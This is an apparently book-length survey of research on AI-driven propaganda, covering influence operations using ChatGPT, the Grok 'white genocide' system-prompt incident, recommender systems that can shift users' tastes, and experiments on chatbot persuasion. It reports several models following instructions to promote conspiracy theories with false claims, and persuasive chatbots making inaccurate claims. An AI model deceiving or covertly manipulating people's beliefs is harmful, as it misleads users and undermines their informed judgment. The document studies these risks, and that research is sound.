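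False personas can now hold conversations, which is a larger change. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) imagines a local candidate whose software discusses housing with voters, learns that one of them cares most about schools and adjusts its argument. He thinks such a system could run on a single laptop at very little cost. In experiments for *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), he found that even small models could keep up a persona with stable views and style. That stability may also help investigators detect such personas.

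Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit without telling its users. Between late 2024 and early 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The researchers reported in a draft that the accounts changed minds several times as often as human commenters, but they dropped plans to publish after an outcry. The comparison was weak because the researchers had not randomly assigned users to human or AI replies.

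Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 of "swarms", groups of AI accounts that remember past exchanges, divide up the work and adapt together with little human supervision. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular without copying any sentences. This is plausible given what models can do, but nobody has measured how much a swarm would change opinions in a real population. Swarms would also be hard to find, and Olejnik knows of no state agency or platform that systematically identifies large AI-run operations.

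### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The site used fictional journalists to help spread more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Most of the site's other articles were filler that made it look genuine.

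Until September 2023 the site copied its filler from other outlets almost word for word. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One article appeared with a note that it favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. The operators also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to choose which to use.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even though the baseline was a busy period that excluded a slump just before the switch. The site also covered a wider range of topics, because it no longer depended on sources that already had the slant it wanted. It could take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add a cynical tone.

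To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly but not significantly more persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators thus got more articles without losing quality. But other things at the site may have changed at the same time, and the survey paid people to read articles that most Americans would never have seen.

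An earlier experiment tested GPT-3, a model that is now obsolete. In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues gave 8,221 Americans articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns or articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same topics (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
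|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, with a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

These effects are much larger than those of political advertisements, probably because most people had no opinion on such obscure claims and answered straight after reading. When Goldstein and colleagues improved the prompt and counted only the most persuasive of three outputs on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same survey results to choose the outputs, and some will have scored highest by luck. GPT-3 could already roughly match working propagandists, so there was little to gain from using later models to write better articles of the same kind.

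### What the 2026 threat reports show

AI companies publish reports on the propagandists they catch using their models. OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A 1 means the posts stayed on one platform among the operation's own accounts, and a 6 means they provoked a policy response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material travelled, not how many people it convinced.

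| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese networks, June | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| Russian "institute", August | Posts promoting its website | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists, October | Polishing articles and writing to editors | 4 |
| The same Iranian group | Batches of comments | 2 |
| Russian "research center", October | Reports to a superior, some forgeries | 5 |

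The Chinese operators used the plain-folks device, posing as American mothers, clerks and students. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one network that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, though most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres, and it notes that the campaign used concerns Americans already had. The August operation relied on transfer and testimonial. Its "International Burke Institute" claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

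In its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI gave an operation a rating of 5 for the first time. Russians ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and they, rather than a model, seem to have written much of its research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, which the government had to deny (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026). An Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under seven false names in about a dozen outlets, but few readers commented on them or shared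 them.

The operators also boasted to their superiors about events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore warned against accepting their claims of impact without evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed since 2024, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, which post the kind of content that AI produces most easily.

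This evidence has a serious gap because OpenAI sees only people who use its own models. Careful operators can run a freely available model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Investigators may then have to rely on the text itself. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identified AI writing in another campaign from leaked prompts and repeated phrasing, but a propagandist who proofread the text would leave fewer of these traces.

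### Can a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory?

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The finding suggested that AI might be better at correcting falsehoods than spreading them.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could increase belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and then rated their belief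 again.

GPT-4o moved people about equally far in both directions, with or without its safety training. The last study used four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued against a theory, belief fell by 17 to 25 points. When the researchers told the models to argue for one, they got these results:

| Model | Followed the instruction | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
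|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the instruction. Its developer had evidently found a way to prevent this misuse, at least with these prompts.

In the third study, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also helped. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to refute them hardly changed. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing facts. When it did argue for the theory as instructed, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It did this by card stacking, choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so fact-checkers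 who examine one claim at a time would find little to object to.

When participants then read a correction of the chatbot's false claims, they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But they got that correction immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what the chatbot had told them. Someone misled by propaganda at home may never get one.

Costello and colleagues did find an advantage for truth in what people were willing to post. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the proportion rose by only about nine points, which could be chance, though private beliefs moved about as far in both cases. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, so a chatbot that misleads one person will not necessarily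 start a rumour. However, the posts were mock ones, and the results are weak evidence about firm believers or sceptics because all the participants began undecided.

### When the owner steers the chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience that a propagandist using fake accounts would have to find. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with text about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. A South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary in February of that year. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, and grew up in South Africa, had repeatedly promoted similar claims.

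xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's standing instructions, or system prompt, but didn't name the person responsible. In February, it had also blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, but outsiders have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use. A company can also build in a slant during training.

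Users noticed within hours because the claims were so out of place. They would have had more trouble noticing an instruction that affected only answers about South Africa. Nobody measured whether Grok changed any opinions that day, but a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues suggests that an AI system with a less obvious bias can. About 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant designed to favour one side. Those people tended to argue for that side and to lean towards it in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the assistant's slant. Effects of this kind may be small, since eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

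### Does demand limit propaganda?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, because people who want false stories can already find more than they could read, and most people don't want them. The Russian operation of 2016 fits this view. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on the Russian posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The study can't rule out small effects, or effects from news coverage of the operation.

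One argument is that people often want an answer without caring where it comes from. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, possibly so that chatbots will pick them up. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found a rate of only 5%, mostly on questions that reliable sources had barely covered. Mass-produced text may therefore matter on obscure topics and in languages with few good news sites, but very little elsewhere.

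The German case is a stronger reply. In the five weeks after Hitler became chancellor, control of the radio changed and so did its effect on votes, though listeners' tastes can't have changed much. Demand mainly limits propagandists who must attract their own audience. It gives much less protection against a government that takes over a broadcaster, or an owner who changes the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people already use.

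## Recommender systems: influence by selection

The owner of a social network can also influence people by choosing which of other people's posts they see. Recommender systems make that choice automatically. Researchers have known for years that this changes what people see, but they have found it harder to establish whether it changes what people think. The best experiments seem at first to contradict each other.

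### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X's feed shows in detail how ranking works. Each time someone opens it, a model predicts about sixty possible responses to each of a few thousand candidate posts, including copying the link and reporting the post. X based the model on its Grok technology and removed all hand-engineered features, so the estimates come from patterns in users' past behaviour. A post's score is the weighted sum of these estimates:

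score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a response and *w* its weight, which is negative for unwelcome responses.

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's analysis of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one viewer will take that action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.023, about as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it.

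The system then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, so that one author doesn't fill the feed, and the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It selects the top 50 posts and shows about 35 of them.

Small changes in the weights can reorder a feed. Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for the woman with insomnia. One is a nurse's calm advice about sleep, and the other is a furious attack on doctors who prescribe sleeping pills. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1.

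| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 11% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply has weight 4 | 0.20 + 0.04 = **0.24** | 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23 |
| Score if a reply has weight 5 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.11 + 0.15 = **0.26** |

Raising the weight on replies from 4 to 5 ranks the angry post first, though the engineer who made the change may only have wanted more conversation.

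Real weights have changed by much more than this. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet and 54 times that of a like, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP. By August 2026, a reply had ten times the weight of a like, although the ratio was 40 for original posts by people who follow each other. The comparison is rough because the models that estimate the probabilities have changed too.

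Published weights also reveal little about a system's effects. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but that doesn't mean two to four times as many people saw them. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system then responds to them.

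### The feedback loop

Suppose the woman replies to the angry post, and to another like it the next day. The system now estimates that she has a 4% chance of replying to such posts. Even if the engineer restores the old weight of 4, the angry post scores 0.11 + 0.16 = 0.27, which is still higher than the calm post's score.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an algorithm trained on users' behaviour determines what they see, which in turn changes their behaviour. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across users than considered judgments. A system that learns from behaviour therefore learns mostly about those reactions, even when people would prefer something else on reflection.

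Ziv Epstein and colleagues looked for signs of this loop on X. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users, who also filled in a questionnaire about 19 values such as tolerance and dominance. Posts from accounts people followed tended to fit their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. The likely reason, according to *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), is that people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they didn't, and replies seemed to have an outsized influence on later recommendations despite making up only 6.8% of interactions.

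The pattern was stronger for Democrats, possibly because X had more right-wing posts for them to argue with. Epstein's study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the recommendations. X may also have changed since. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said recommendations of such posts had fallen about tenfold, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked his claim.

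### Changing people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy

As described earlier, a recommender rewarded for engagement over weeks or months has an incentive to make its users easier to engage. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how it could do this by changing users' tastes.

They represent a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and a post as another list, *x*ₜ. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the value of the user's engagement, *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. Suppose the woman's tastes are 0.8 for gardening and 0.2 for politics. A gardening post is then worth 0.8 and a political post 0.2, so a short-sighted system shows her gardening. But suppose ten political posts in a row would change her tastes to 0.3 for gardening and 0.9 for politics. A far-sighted system would lose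 0.6 on each of those ten posts and gain 0.1 on every later one, so it would make up the loss after sixty more posts.

Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people with those tastes respond more strongly or more predictably. Carroll and colleagues simulated users who all started with similar tastes, behaved more predictably if their tastes moved in certain directions, and adapted to what they expected to see. The table gives the total engagement that three recommenders achieved, judged by three sets of tastes. "Undisturbed" tastes are those the users would have developed if the system had shown them random posts.

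| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by undisturbed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system achieved the most engagement by moving users towards a single set of tastes. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up choosing was worthless. The short-sighted system shifted users' tastes in the same way, but less, so a short horizon does not guarantee that tastes will stay the same.

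To design the penalty, Carroll and colleagues measured how far a shift had gone by comparing the value of the chosen posts under two sets of tastes:

*D* = sum over time of (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · *x*ₜ)

*u*ˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for tastes the designer considers safe, such as the starting ones. After the woman's shift, each political post adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the distance. Deciding which tastes are safe is difficult. Holding people to their starting tastes would stop them from discovering anything, and nobody develops tastes by looking at random posts. Carroll and colleagues present both baselines as rough ways to flag shifts that deserve a closer look.

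The simulation proves that the incentive can work but doesn't measure how often it does. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a far-sighted system would benefit from changing its users, and they acknowledged that nobody had measured such manipulation in practice, which still seems to be true. YouTube was once the favourite example, because many people believed its recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later studies found viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

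### Experiments on real feeds

The largest experiments were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In one, which had more than 40,000 participants, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the algorithmic one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also left opinions unchanged. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily altered its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the algorithmic feed may have shown less of it than usual.

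Milli and colleagues examined the immediate effect of individual posts. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

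Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets it showed them.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of 2024 and saw at least some political posts. The experiment altered their feeds for a week, because reading one hostile tweet may sour someone's mood for only a few minutes. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other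 party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one randomly chosen group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings were 2.1 degrees higher in the group that saw fewer hostile posts than in its control group, and 2.5 degrees lower in the group that saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan hostility, which sounds large mainly because national averages move slowly. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree increase ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect was not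 detectable the next day. Moving the posts down did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X, which undermines the argument that a platform with a calmer feed must lose its audience.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm as the company had built it. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The differences below are in percentage points, compared with people who kept their existing feed.

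| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The group that switched it off was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference. Switching the algorithm on moved opinion across all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

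X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts (17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed) and fewer posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). Elon Musk may not have caused the tilt toward conservative posts, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. By the end, people who had switched to the algorithm had followed enough new accounts that their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservatives. This is the closest anyone has come to observing a lasting preference shift outside a simulation. But people may simply have found accounts they liked, so it doesn't show that the system changed them because doing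 so made them easier to satisfy.

One weakness is that the people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but people who avoid algorithmic feeds may also react to them unusually. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

### Why the results differ

Meta's experiments measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either. If the algorithm influences people partly through the accounts they follow, three months without it may be too short to reverse the effects of years of exposure. The results from Facebook and X are therefore more compatible than they look, but this explanation is still a hypothesis for Facebook, where nobody has tested switching the algorithm on.

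The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed reorders the whole feed, and some of the resulting changes may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility, so they had a better chance of finding an effect on hostility.

Opinions about the news are also easier to change than party loyalties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer than seven weeks to shift. Most Americans had firm views about the candidates in 2020, but fewer probably had firm views in 2023 about investigations that were still unfolding.

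None of these experiments could measure how ranking affects what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people learn what to post by seeing which messages ranking rewards. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see these too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people in an experiment does not change the overall supply of posts, so any increase in angry posts affects both the treatment and control groups. Small differences between the groups are therefore compatible with a large effect on everyone, but they are not evidence of one.

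### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

Ranking determines what people see, while other features affect how long they keep looking. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so there is no natural place to stop. Aza Raskin, who designed an early version in 2006, later said he regretted it. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Notifications bring people back after they have left.

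Designers often compare feeds to slot machines. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals pressed a lever persistently if it delivered food unpredictably. A feed also rewards people unpredictably, because most posts are dull but the next might be wonderful. After enough repetitions, a person may open the app whenever she is bored, without deciding to. Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou found in 2021 that 89% of the smartphone interactions they recorded began without a notification. Their study followed only 37 people, but it suggests that turning off notifications won't break an established habit.

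The best evidence that people use social media more than they want to comes from an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who received an app that let them set their own daily limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over twelve weeks, without being paid to. Others were paid to cut back for three weeks and still used the apps less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly habit. Allcott and colleagues estimated that lack of self-control accounted for 31% of social media use, though that figure depends on their economic model.

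The effects of individual features are less certain. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 Netflix users and found that those who turned autoplay off watched less. Few comparable experiments isolate the effect of infinite scroll, partly because only the platforms can easily remove it.

Habit differs from addiction, which involves symptoms such as withdrawal and serious damage to the rest of someone's life. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that 18% of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Younger users may be worse off. The World Health Organization's European office found signs of problematic social media use in 11% of adolescents in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. Such surveys don't show whether the design of the apps caused the problems or whether unhappy teenagers use them more. Courts and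 lawmakers are already acting on these worries, and pressure from American states has led Meta to agree to new settings for teenagers (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

### Can a selection of honest posts be manipulative?

Suppose everything in the woman's feed is true and its authors mean what they write. A defender of the platform can argue that it hasn't manipulated her. No one can read everything, so someone or something has to choose what she sees, as editors and librarians have long done for readers. She decided whom to follow, and on X she can switch to the chronological feed. If she keeps reading quarrels about medicine, perhaps she likes them, and a critic who calls the platform's selection manipulation may just disapprove of her taste.

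A selection can mislead a user even if every item in it is honest. Suppose supporters of a party she opposes write 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hostile. Her feed shows her ten of the posts, including five hostile ones. If she takes these as typical, she will think half of the posts are hostile when the true figure is one in twenty, and the selection will have given her a false belief about the party's millions of supporters.

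Recommender systems are also less like newspaper editors than they seem, because their choices are harder to scrutinize. Critics can compare a newspaper's front page with others and complain about it because every buyer sees the same one, whereas each person's feed is different. People are bad at noticing how their feeds have changed. In Piccardi's experiment, about three-quarters of participants, including those in the control groups, reported that the browser extension had not affected their experience of X.

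Milli and colleagues tested the claim that people simply get what they like by asking users whether they wanted each post. The answers supported the claim fairly well for tweets in general but poorly for political ones. Stated preferences aren't a perfect standard either. When they reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the new feed was less angry, mostly because it dropped posts by the user's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents remained about as common as before.

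A feed can therefore manipulate people even if every post in it is honest. An owner who secretly promoted his own party's honest posts, for example, would be manipulating users through hidden influence. A system that only predicts replies is a harder case, as is the anger-promoting feed discussed earlier, because accounts of manipulation disagree about whether it requires intent. If it doesn't, the strongest charge against engagement ranking is that Twitter's "For You" feed showed users political posts that they said they wanted less than the ones it replaced.

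## Persuasion by argument in conversations with AI

Unlike a feed, which influences people without arguing for anything, a chatbot can argue and answer each objection as it comes up. Researchers have instructed language models to change people's minds about taxes, candidates and charities, and have compared the models with crowd workers, debating champions and professional fundraisers. The models were more persuasive in most of these comparisons. They seem to change opinions mainly by making many factual claims quickly. Some people find this reassuring because they consider giving evidence the honest way to persuade.

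### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran probably the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They paid British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models, in more than 91,000 conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points on this scale towards the position it argued for, which does not mean that 9.4% of them switched sides.

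Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive than its message. A month later, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
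| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than post-training did. Larger models were clearly more persuasive only among those that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

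The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need access to a leading company's model. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations barely made them more persuasive.

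The instruction to use facts and evidence was more persuasive than seven alternatives. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners value did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversation.

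The researchers had a model with web access check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions the chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average across the experiments of fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate.

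The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones that support its case.

### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people each talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

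After three rounds of messages, the American chatbots raised support for their candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that gain remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). This effect was much smaller than in the British results but larger than that of a typical political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, roughly one voter in ten began supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States, The Spokesman-Review reported. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points. This may be because most voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, whom Americans had been debating for nine years.

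Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. Olejnik notes that chatbots told to avoid factual claims were less persuasive. The accuracy of the claims, however, did not help predict persuasion. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

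### AI against debating champions and fundraisers

A chatbot that persuades better than a short advertisement may still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, a computer matched each participant with a human or an AI persuader for a typed conversation about one of ten British policy questions. Participants weren't told which they had. Ordinary crowd workers acting as persuaders could win £10, and the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

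| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

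The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the ten policy questions themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over them was 3.1 to 6.1 points. No human did better than the AI's average. Of the people who had opposed the position under discussion, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

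The coaching tool let the debaters question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

The coached debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, the gap closed, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

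Some rules handicapped the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might have done better.

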